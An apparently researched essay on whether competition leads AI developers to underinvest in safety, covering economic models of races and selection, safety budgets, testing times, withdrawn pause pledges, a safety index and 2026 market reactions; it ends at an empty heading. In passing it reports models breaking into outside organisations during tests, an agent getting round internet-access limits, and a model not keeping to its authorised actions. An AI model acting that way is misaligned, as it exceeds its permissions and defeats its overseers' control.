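Tsoy works out a case in which competition raises safety spending. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as the travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each agency over a fee, the agencies add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for travellers. Accidents cost only the agencies money. The cost of serving one customer is

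$$\text{cost} = a + \frac{h}{N^{\beta}}$$

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, h is the penalty for imperfect training, N is the effective amount of safety training and β says how quickly more training helps. (Tsoy writes b for the penalty, a letter already in use above.)

An agency with fewer accidents can serve customers more cheaply and take some from its competitors. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, each agency does more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose five agencies sell fairly similar trips (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 would mean identical) and β is 0.5. If the agencies do training of their own, the paper's formulas give a total per agency about 2.4 times the most profitable level for the industry. That total is also about 12% above the level that maximises the sum of profits and customers' benefits from the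 product, which Tsoy calls market welfare. This measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so exceeding that level doesn't make the training excessive.

The supplier's safety training helps every agency at once, but the supplier receives only the share of the benefit that it can bargain for. Suppose it gets 40% through a subscription fee, and its training is only partly useful for travel (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). It would then do about 16% of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. In this case the agencies make up the shortfall themselves, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but five companies pay separately for work that one could have done for all of them. The agencies would be willing to pay the supplier to do more, but this doesn't happen when each bargains separately.

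The supplier in Tsoy's model invests less when it charges by the token than when it charges a subscription, because token fees discourage agencies from using its AI. In the example with five agencies, it would do about half as much safety training under token fees. Anthropic and its competitors earn a lot from usage fees, but Tsoy's model is too simplified to predict how they would behave under subscriptions.

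The reassuring half of this result doesn't apply to hidden safety work. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, and studies common errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows, rather than catastrophic risks. Neither a travel agency nor a hospital has much reason to pay for protection against a bioweapons expert, so if the supplier doesn't do that work, nobody further down the chain will.

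According to Tsoy, the pattern remains similar when the supplier is made liable for accidents. More competition among agencies can also lower total safety training, because competition reduces the profits that fund this training.

### Faster growth against a small chance of ruin

Everything so far concerns developers that respond to rewards. The selection effect needs no response. Imagine two developers of equal size that never change their habits. The careful one grows 2.8-fold a year. The hasty one skips some tests, releases sooner and grows 3.0-fold. After five years, their sizes relative to the start are

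$$2.8^5 \approx 172 \qquad\qquad 3.0^5 = 243$$

The hasty developer now has about 58.5% of their combined size, although it began each year with a seemingly trivial advantage.

If rushing adds a 5% chance each year of a failure that destroys the hasty developer, its chance of surviving five years is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Anyone comparing the two companies in the fifth year would therefore most likely see that the hasty developer is larger and has had no such failure. Even when the cases in which it was destroyed are counted as zero, its average size is about 188, compared with 172 for the careful developer.

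The break-even point is easy to find. Haste wins on average as long as the extra yearly chance of ruin is below

$$1 - \frac{2.8}{3.0} \approx 6.7\%$$

If haste raised growth only from 2.95-fold to 3.0-fold, the limit would be about 1.7%. Selection therefore works against recklessness only when the risk to the company is large compared with the growth gained from haste. The comparison excludes harm to outsiders, so a failure that killed thousands of people would count the same as a bankruptcy caused by accounting fraud.

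These growth rates couldn't last, because a company that grew 3.0-fold a year from $47 billion of run-rate revenue would pass $11 trillion in the fifth year. As growth slows, a fixed yearly risk of ruin matters more, so selection favours haste mainly while the market is young. We have assumed that investors don't give more capital to whichever developer is growing faster. If they did, they could strengthen the effect in those years.

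### When one company's accident hurts all of them

The hasty developer's 5% risk of an accident lowers its expected market share only because the careful developer would survive the accident. If the public reacted by shutting down both developers, or by halving their business, the hasty developer would keep its 58.5% share of whatever remained. The careful developer would have given up growth without gaining any protection. Like the hasty developer, it would have a 77% chance of avoiding a shutdown, and its average size after five years would fall from 172 to about 133.

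After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, public anger and new regulation damaged the whole American nuclear industry. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan closed nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of operators who had done nothing wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* predicts that a comparable AI accident would harm every developer, which gives each one a reason to cut corners, since its competitors would bear most of the harm.

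The nuclear industry also shows that companies can respond to a shared risk. After Three Mile Island, American operators realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute circulated report cards and relied mostly on peer pressure, and the operators' own insurance company later used the inspections to set premiums. The scheme raised safety standards across the industry. But operators created it only after an accident, and it had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke their licences.

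Even developers who care only about the public good could release a dangerous model. If five such developers each independently have a 10% chance of misjudging the model as safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer's judgment determines whether the model is released.

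### Models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model a race to build a transformative AI system. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

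If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. The risk also disappears if μ rises to 2, because differences in capability then usually decide the race and skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

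In the model, benchmark scores act as information about each team's capability. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the highest safety level the leading team can safely choose is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could overtake it by choosing a lower one. With two teams, the average risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. A public benchmark provides this sort of information, so an accurate one might make a close race more dangerous even though it helps customers. A developer far ahead of the others would learn from the same benchmark that it had time to spare.

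Later work replaces the single calculated race with a population of developers who copy whichever strategies have been succeeding. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues let developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them to move faster, at the risk of a setback. When a developer can win the whole market quickly, those who ignore safety win the race and society is worse off. But rewards and the common good conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing. When the race is long, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that helps in one set of conditions could do harm in another.

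### How frontier developers differ from these models

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so selection among them is less reliable than in a large population, where some reckless members fail each year and the average outcome follows the odds. With two developers, the outcome could depend on one accident. If the hasty developer in the growth example failed in its second year, customers and investors would move to the careful one, and caution would appear to have been the better strategy all along. A small group can also reach agreements more easily than a large one, but if one member breaks an agreement and pulls ahead, fewer others are left to compete with it.

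The models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Founders who control the votes, as at Anthropic, can choose more safety than the market rewards. In the two-task model, they raise d. But the race model suggests that their convictions could also reduce safety, because a founder who is sure that a less responsible rival would misuse the technology has high enmity (e), which leads to less caution.

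Imitation can both reduce and increase safety work. Competitors can see when a developer releases a model and how well it scores, but not how many weaknesses it fixed beforehand. If they copy only what they see, they will copy a successful company's speed but not its testing. Published safety methods, however, are easy to copy, and a developer that doesn't have to invent a method itself may do more safety work than it otherwise would. Copying also makes leads shorter and therefore less valuable. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, led the best American models for only a few days, which is far from a race with one winner. But short leads also mean that developers have to keep racing.

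Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume that all safety work slows a team down. If some of it makes a product better, a developer in a hurry will do that part anyway, and competition will reduce only the rest. AI developers in a race would then still do plenty of work to stop a coding agent from deleting a customer's files, but they would spend less time checking whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

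## Evidence on safety spending, testing time and withdrawn commitments

The race models predict that hurried developers will cut the safety work that customers don't notice. Safety budgets would be the natural way to test this, but frontier developers don't appear to publish audited figures for them.

Ordinary company accounts don't show how much is spent on safety, because they classify costs by what was bought rather than by its purpose. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, of which $7.33 billion paid for computing and cloud capacity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Safety work uses some of the computing and some of the salaries.

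The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that investors saw in September 2026, and that it described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic also told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. In the two-task model, this statement implies that k is positive for Anthropic's scarcest resources.

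thezvi takes a headcount of about 5,300 and revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee from the public version of the prospectus. Neither figure shows how many of those employees work on safety. OpenAI filed for its own share sale confidentially, so outsiders can't read its prospectus.

### What counts as safety, and how much is enough

Even an honest developer could report very different figures for the share of its research and development spending that goes to safety, depending on what it counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including $200 million on finding dangerous capabilities, $300 million on monitoring the AI agents that work inside the company, and $1.5 billion on training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If it counts only the search for dangerous capabilities as safety, the share is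 2%. Adding the monitoring makes it 5%, and adding the training as well makes it 20%. But customers pay for a model that follows instructions, so much of the $1.5 billion is ordinary product development.

Judging whether developers underinvest in safety also requires a standard of comparison, and nobody has a reliable estimate of what preventing rare catastrophes is worth to society. Even if an audit confirmed that a developer spent 5% on safety, that could be too little or too much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* concludes that developers do too little safety research, but it argues largely from economic theory, and its author works for an AI insurance company.

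Researchers' opinions offer a rough outside standard for judging how much priority safety research gets. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It found that 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The survey's definition of safety research excluded any reduction in risk that better capabilities would bring anyway, so it roughly matches the safety work that benchmark scores and revenue don't reflect.

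Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. The question was about society as a whole, so a respondent could think that universities and governments should do more while developers were already doing their share.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's post *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

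For Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team. They said the team never got anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to one of them, nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year.

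The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount. If that amount was 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If the company had 1,000 units by 2026, it could have kept that year's part of the promise with 0.5% of its computing power.

Commercial pressure probably contributed to the failure. OpenAI was short of chips while demand for ChatGPT was growing, and chips used to serve paying customers weren't available for safety experiments. Sutskever had also helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive for a few days in November 2023, which may have left the team with little goodwill among OpenAI's leaders. Managers may also have doubted that the team's research would work. Kahn's sources establish fairly well that the team was short of chips, but not which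 of these reasons mattered most.

The failure did harm OpenAI. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so a competitor gained a leading safety researcher, although the loss would not have appeared in benchmark scores or revenue.

### Anthropic's 6%

The best current figure on safety spending comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how the company divides its computing power. About 6% of its computing power for AI research and development went to safety during the week of 13–20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

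Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and press accounts differ on what it measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) describes it as the share of computing power for AI-driven research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing used by AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a range of 6% to 12% and describes the purpose as safety monitoring. The 6% figure is safer to use because the detailed accounts agree on it.

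Anthropic's 6% estimate can be converted into a rough ceiling in dollars. The company's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $540 million, or 3.3% of revenue. The real amount was probably lower, because much of the computing served customers. But Anthropic calls 6% a conservative estimate, and a busy week in July may not represent the previous six months.

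Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, as Anthropic acknowledges, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Mint reports that one automated system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents flags roughly 100,000 records of their work a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. A company could double the number of people who read those cases and barely change the share of its computing power that goes to safety.

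Some of this monitoring stops agents before they damage Anthropic's own systems, so the company would have a reason to pay for it even if it cared nothing about outsiders. The 6% figure therefore probably overstates hidden safety work by including this monitoring, and understates it by leaving out salaries.

One week of data can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital, like chips, instead of labour. The aim is to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. With such figures from several developers over several years, a researcher could check whether safety's share falls when a competitor takes the lead. Such a pattern would be much better evidence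 of an incentive effect than any single percentage.

### Safety research in published papers

Published safety research is easier to count than safety spending. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability. They counted 383 among the companies' 2,540 papers (15%) and 795 among the universities' 6,899 (12%).

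This appears to be evidence against the idea that commercial developers neglect safety more than other researchers do, but published papers may overstate safety's share of company research. Companies have a strong reason to keep capability research secret, while a safety paper can earn them goodwill without helping a competitor much. Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep research findings to themselves. If the companies had written twice as many non-safety papers as they published, the safety share would fall from 15% to about 8%.

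Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The companies concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. The researchers suspect that commercial incentives discourage companies from publishing anything that makes a product on the market look harmful.

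That reading is plausible, but it fits poorly with the claim about hidden safety work. Looking for dangerous capabilities before release is among the most hidden kinds of safety work, yet the companies publish more on this side. They might prefer it because it is less embarrassing than evidence of harm to current users. Training a model to behave well also makes a better product.

### How long testing takes

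In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but some testers of o3, a new reasoning model, got less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

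OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could well be true of much of the work. A thousand automated attacks can run at the same time, so a test can shrink from months to days and still cover more ground. OpenAI's claim is less convincing for flaws that testers find by trying something, thinking about the result and trying something else, and automation might not have found what GPT-4's testers took two months to find.

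Criddle's sources blamed competition and the pressure to release models quickly. Of all the evidence on OpenAI, their account comes closest to describing how people inside a company would experience the incentive effect. But the sources were anonymous, and GPT-4 sets a high baseline for comparison because OpenAI had no serious competitor when it was testing that model and knew far less about what such a model could do. Some shortening of testing time was reasonable as testers gained experience.

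Outsiders know even less about testing windows in 2026. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, a gap shorter than Developer A's four months of testing. However, a developer can start testing a model while it is still in training, and can work on two models at once.

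Even a long test before public release can come too late to catch the risks of using a model inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess those risks before, rather than after, staff use a model widely. Delaying internal use would slow the company's own research, even when no customer is waiting for the model.

### Models without safety reports

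Some developers have released a model before publishing its safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google called the March release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier. The model card for xAI's Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the model's release.

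These cases are better evidence of developers' priorities than of how much testing they did. A developer that publishes its results late may still have run every test, but outsiders have no evidence of that in the meantime. If customers had wanted the report as much as the model, Google would presumably have had both ready on the same day. Customers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks without the report, which suggests that few of them insisted on it.

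Stanford HAI found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Developers may have disclosed less partly because they feared that describing their training data would help competitors copy them. That fear doesn't explain why the safety reports were late, since developers did eventually publish them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to stop training more capable models, or hold them back, if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Keeping that promise would have cost Anthropic the most revenue in a close race, when customers could most easily switch to another developer.

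Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew the promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Instead, it would publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps describing its plans for safety work and Risk Reports assessing the dangers. Anthropic updated the policy again in August, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*.

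Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause was that the world could become less safe if only one careful developer paused. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, it argued, and the careful one would lose its place at the frontier, where it can do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that tests were often too crude to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the change was not a surrender to commercial pressure.

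Kaplan's denial is weak evidence by itself, since a company that had surrendered would be unlikely to admit it. But the reasoning for the change doesn't depend on revenue. Version 3.0 follows nearly the same rule as the leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, and that team had no customers. Both a founder who feared a reckless rival and an investor who feared losing customers would want this change.

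Competition is therefore part of Anthropic's own explanation, so this is stronger evidence of an incentive effect than the dispute over OpenAI's chips. It is weaker evidence that benchmark scores or revenue were the cause, because two developers with no customers and no published scores could still each refuse to be the first to stop.

Critics reply that a pledge to pause is worth little if it lapses whenever competitors are close. If all the leading developers adopted that condition and remained closely matched, they could all keep their pledges without any of them ever pausing. Conditional pledges might still help if each developer would pause once the others did, because a single agreement could then stop them all. Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down together is consistent with hoping for such an agreement, but also with preferring never to have to slow down.

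The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risks of automating AI research, and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

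METR also had a significant objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, dropped that objection but kept the criticisms of the survey. So the new system can improve a report, but unlike the old promise, it doesn't commit Anthropic to stop if the report is unconvincing.

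Nobody knows whether the old promise would have stopped anything. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, and OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026. A developer can delay or pause training without a pledge, but customers and competitors can't count on it to do so.

### The AI Safety Index

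The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers on their safety practices twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from published documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas that together cover 37 indicators, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1.

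The table compares the overall scores with those from a year earlier in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and also shows two of the six areas. Existential safety covers preparation for AI that people could lose control of.

| Developer | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
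| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | no score | 0.87 | D− | D | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | no score | 0.33 | F | D− | F |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored higher in 2026, and xAI scored lower. That doesn't look like an industry abandoning safety as competition grows. But the indicators changed between editions, and Anthropic's gain of 0.02 is too small to be meaningful when the scores are averages of seven people's judgments. OpenAI also had a higher grade, a C+, in December 2025.

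The reviewers were much harsher about promises. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. They called this moving the goalposts. The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His accusation goes further than the revised policies do, because withdrawing a promise to pause does not amount to planning an unsafe release.

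Incentives could explain why four companies all retreated from their commitments, but so could a change in political mood or the discovery that the original thresholds were too vague to apply. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had already told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that competition and a lack of regulation were to blame for poor safety practices, but the index doesn't test that explanation.

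The institute's own position may also have affected the grades. It has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Kulp reports that the institute recruited celebrities to sign a statement against work that could lead to superintelligence. A panel of sceptics would probably have given less weight to existential safety and awarded higher grades overall. The ranking is less sensitive to this than the grades are, because the same reviewers judged every company.

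Mistral also objected to the ranking, telling Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about a hospital that configures a model for its own staff, but it doesn't address the risk from someone who wants to make a pathogen and would add no controls.

Because the index is based largely on documents, it also rewards companies for writing good ones. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the survey, so some low grades may reflect missing answers. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which could be a serious failing or partly the result of xAI not replying. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model will behave.

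Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best grades in the ranking and are among the most successful developers. This is a problem for the simplest form of the selection effect, in which the market favours careless companies, so those with the worst grades should be growing at the expense of the others. Success could be the cause of the better grades, since a rich company can afford a large safety team and attracts more scrutiny. The three companies' models are also more capable and need more safeguards, so a C for OpenAI may leave more risk than a D for a company with a weaker model. A fair test would compare developers with similar capabilities and different levels of care, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

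### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Economists can measure safety more directly in other industries, because American employers have to record workplace injuries. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used these records to study listed companies whose profits met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Missing a forecast by a cent can hurt a company's share price, so these companies were more likely than others to have strained to meet theirs.

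Companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher than companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. In a workforce that normally has 40 injuries a year, that would mean two to six more. Caskey and Ozel linked the higher rates to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

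Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries. They should have had even more if the pattern arose only because busy years raise both profits and injuries. The pattern was also stronger where insurance premiums responded less to injury claims, so that the employer paid less for each accident. This is good evidence that managers will sacrifice safety to reach a number that investors watch, particularly when somebody else bears the cost.

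The direction of the effect probably carries over to frontier developers, since outsiders would bear an even larger share of the harm from an AI catastrophe than workers bear from an injury. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because injuries are frequent enough for a manager to notice an increase within a year and correct it, whereas a developer that halved its search for dangerous capabilities might see no change for a decade. Developers also face a different kind of target, since they can lose customers by releasing a model a month late but have no agreed date that they must narrowly meet.

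Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that a shortage of money also makes workplaces more dangerous. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash. They fell after unexpected gains, such as those from a temporary tax break in 2004 that let American companies bring foreign profits home at a lower tax rate. Unexpected changes in cash help to separate the effect of money from the effect of bad management, which could cause both debt and injuries. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so cutting safety spending often left the owners worse off too.

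In contrast to Caskey and Ozel's result, this one suggests that investors who reward growth with capital may also be paying for safety. That matters most for small developers that can barely pay for the chips to train a model, let alone to test it, and little for Anthropic, which has plenty of cash and is short mainly of time and computing capacity. Money also doesn't guarantee care, since xAI got an F although it belongs to SpaceX, which investors valued at about $1.7 trillion when it listed its shares.

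## How investors and customers reacted to the failures and pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, investors and customers learned of several failures that benchmark scores and revenue had not revealed. Four leading developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their own work. These months are a rough test of what happens to a developer when a hidden failure becomes public, or when the developer delays its work for safety.

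If investors and customers punish failure, a developer should lose value or business after news of a break-in. Fear of that loss would give developers a reason to do hidden safety work, so this result would be evidence against the claim that judging developers by benchmark scores and revenue favours careless ones. If investors and customers punish caution, a developer should lose value or business after announcing a pause, which would be strong evidence for the claim. If they react to neither, money will keep going to high scores and fast growth, which would be weaker evidence for it. A loss after a pause could fit either of the first two cases, because investors may also take a pause as a sign that something is wrong.

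### The incidents and the pauses

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-ins by the date they became public. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August. Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google's investors and customers could not react until four months later, when Google disclosed the break-ins on 18 September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

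OpenAI said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

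| 2026 | Event | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models broke into Hugging Face | On 13 August, the press reports annualised revenue above $40bn | The figure may describe sales from before the breach |
| 30 July | Anthropic says Claude broke into three organisations | Its quarterly revenue growth slows from 144% to 47% | Price cuts and unpopular models |
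| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks | On 29 September, the press reports annualised revenue near $70bn | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it paused higher-risk training for several weeks | In November, investors pay more for its shares than the proposed range | Rapid growth, and eleven weeks of other news |
| 12–14 September | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI back slower development | SoftBank's shares fall 10.7% | No OpenAI listing in 2026, SoftBank's debts, the break-ins |
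| 25–28 September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The report of $70bn appears a day later | Too soon for customers to have reacted |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Its shares rise 15.9% | A rebound in AI shares, and expected buying by index funds |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares before November, so nobody can run an ordinary event study of how their investors reacted to the news from July to September. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were listed, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices might hardly have moved even if many customers had abandoned their AI models.

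### SoftBank's fall on 14 September

Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, were the closest thing to a listed share in OpenAI. SoftBank expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October. Amodei published his call for the AI industry to slow down on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman backed it. On Monday, SoftBank's shares closed at ¥5,839, down 10.7% from ¥6,540, according to Mint.

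At first sight, investors seemed to be punishing caution. Yugo Tsuboi, chief strategist at Daiwa Securities, said investors were worried that OpenAI might be worth less than they had expected and were watching for a slower pace of development. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI shares also fell worldwide that day, with chip makers' shares falling hardest. *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (Euronews, 2026) likewise connects the fall in technology shares to the weekend's comments. SoftBank's own troubles would not easily explain why chip makers' shares fell too.

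But SoftBank had several problems. Altman had ruled out a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026, so SoftBank would have to wait longer for a return. Mint also reported that investors were concerned about SoftBank's borrowing, growing competition among AI developers and the recent security breaches. On the day of the fall, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had taken out another loan, of $11.87 billion, to invest in OpenAI. SoftBank was due to repay $25.9 billion of an earlier loan the next day.

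Debt makes a company's shares more sensitive to bad news. Suppose a holding company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $30 billion, which leaves $70 billion for shareholders. If the assets lose 10% of their value, the shareholders lose $10 billion, or 14% of their stake.

SoftBank's shares fell by about 13% during a day's trading in late June after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing until the following year, according to National Herald's *SoftBank shares tumble on reports of possible delay to OpenAI IPO*. They also fell by about 13% on 14 September, measured from the previous close to the day's low of ¥5,678. Reports of a listing delay alone had therefore moved the shares about as much as all the events around 14 September.

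The slowdown call may still have had an effect. Investors had known since June that the listing might be late, so further news of a delay should have surprised them less, and other causes would then have to explain more of the September fall. But large falls in SoftBank's shares were fairly common. Stanciuc calls September's the steepest since 17 July, and Mint calls it the steepest since late June. On either account, the shares had fallen at least as sharply within the previous three months.

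An event study would try to remove the general market movement by calculating an abnormal return:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here R is the share's return on the day, R_m is the return of a market index, and α and β describe how the share normally moves with that index. Suppose an index of AI shares fell by 5% on 14 September, α is 0, and SoftBank's shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the index. We would then expect SoftBank's shares to fall by 7.5%, and the abnormal return would be −3.2%. But if the slowdown call caused the index to fall, the calculation has subtracted most of the effect it was supposed to measure.

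Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns about spillovers from AI news. It gives the example of an Anthropic announcement about a tool for legal work, after which the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. A researcher who compared any one of these companies with its competitors would underestimate the damage, because the competitors' shares fell too.

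Even if the slowdown call did cause much of the fall, investors may have sold because Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, which would reduce chip orders and delay everyone's returns. Selling SoftBank for this reason did not necessarily move money from a careful developer to a hasty one, and only such a move would give a developer an incentive to be less careful than its competitors. The call also showed that the heads of two leading developers thought the technology was moving too fast to be safe, so some investors may have sold because of that danger rather than the expected slowdown.

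### Revenue after the break-ins

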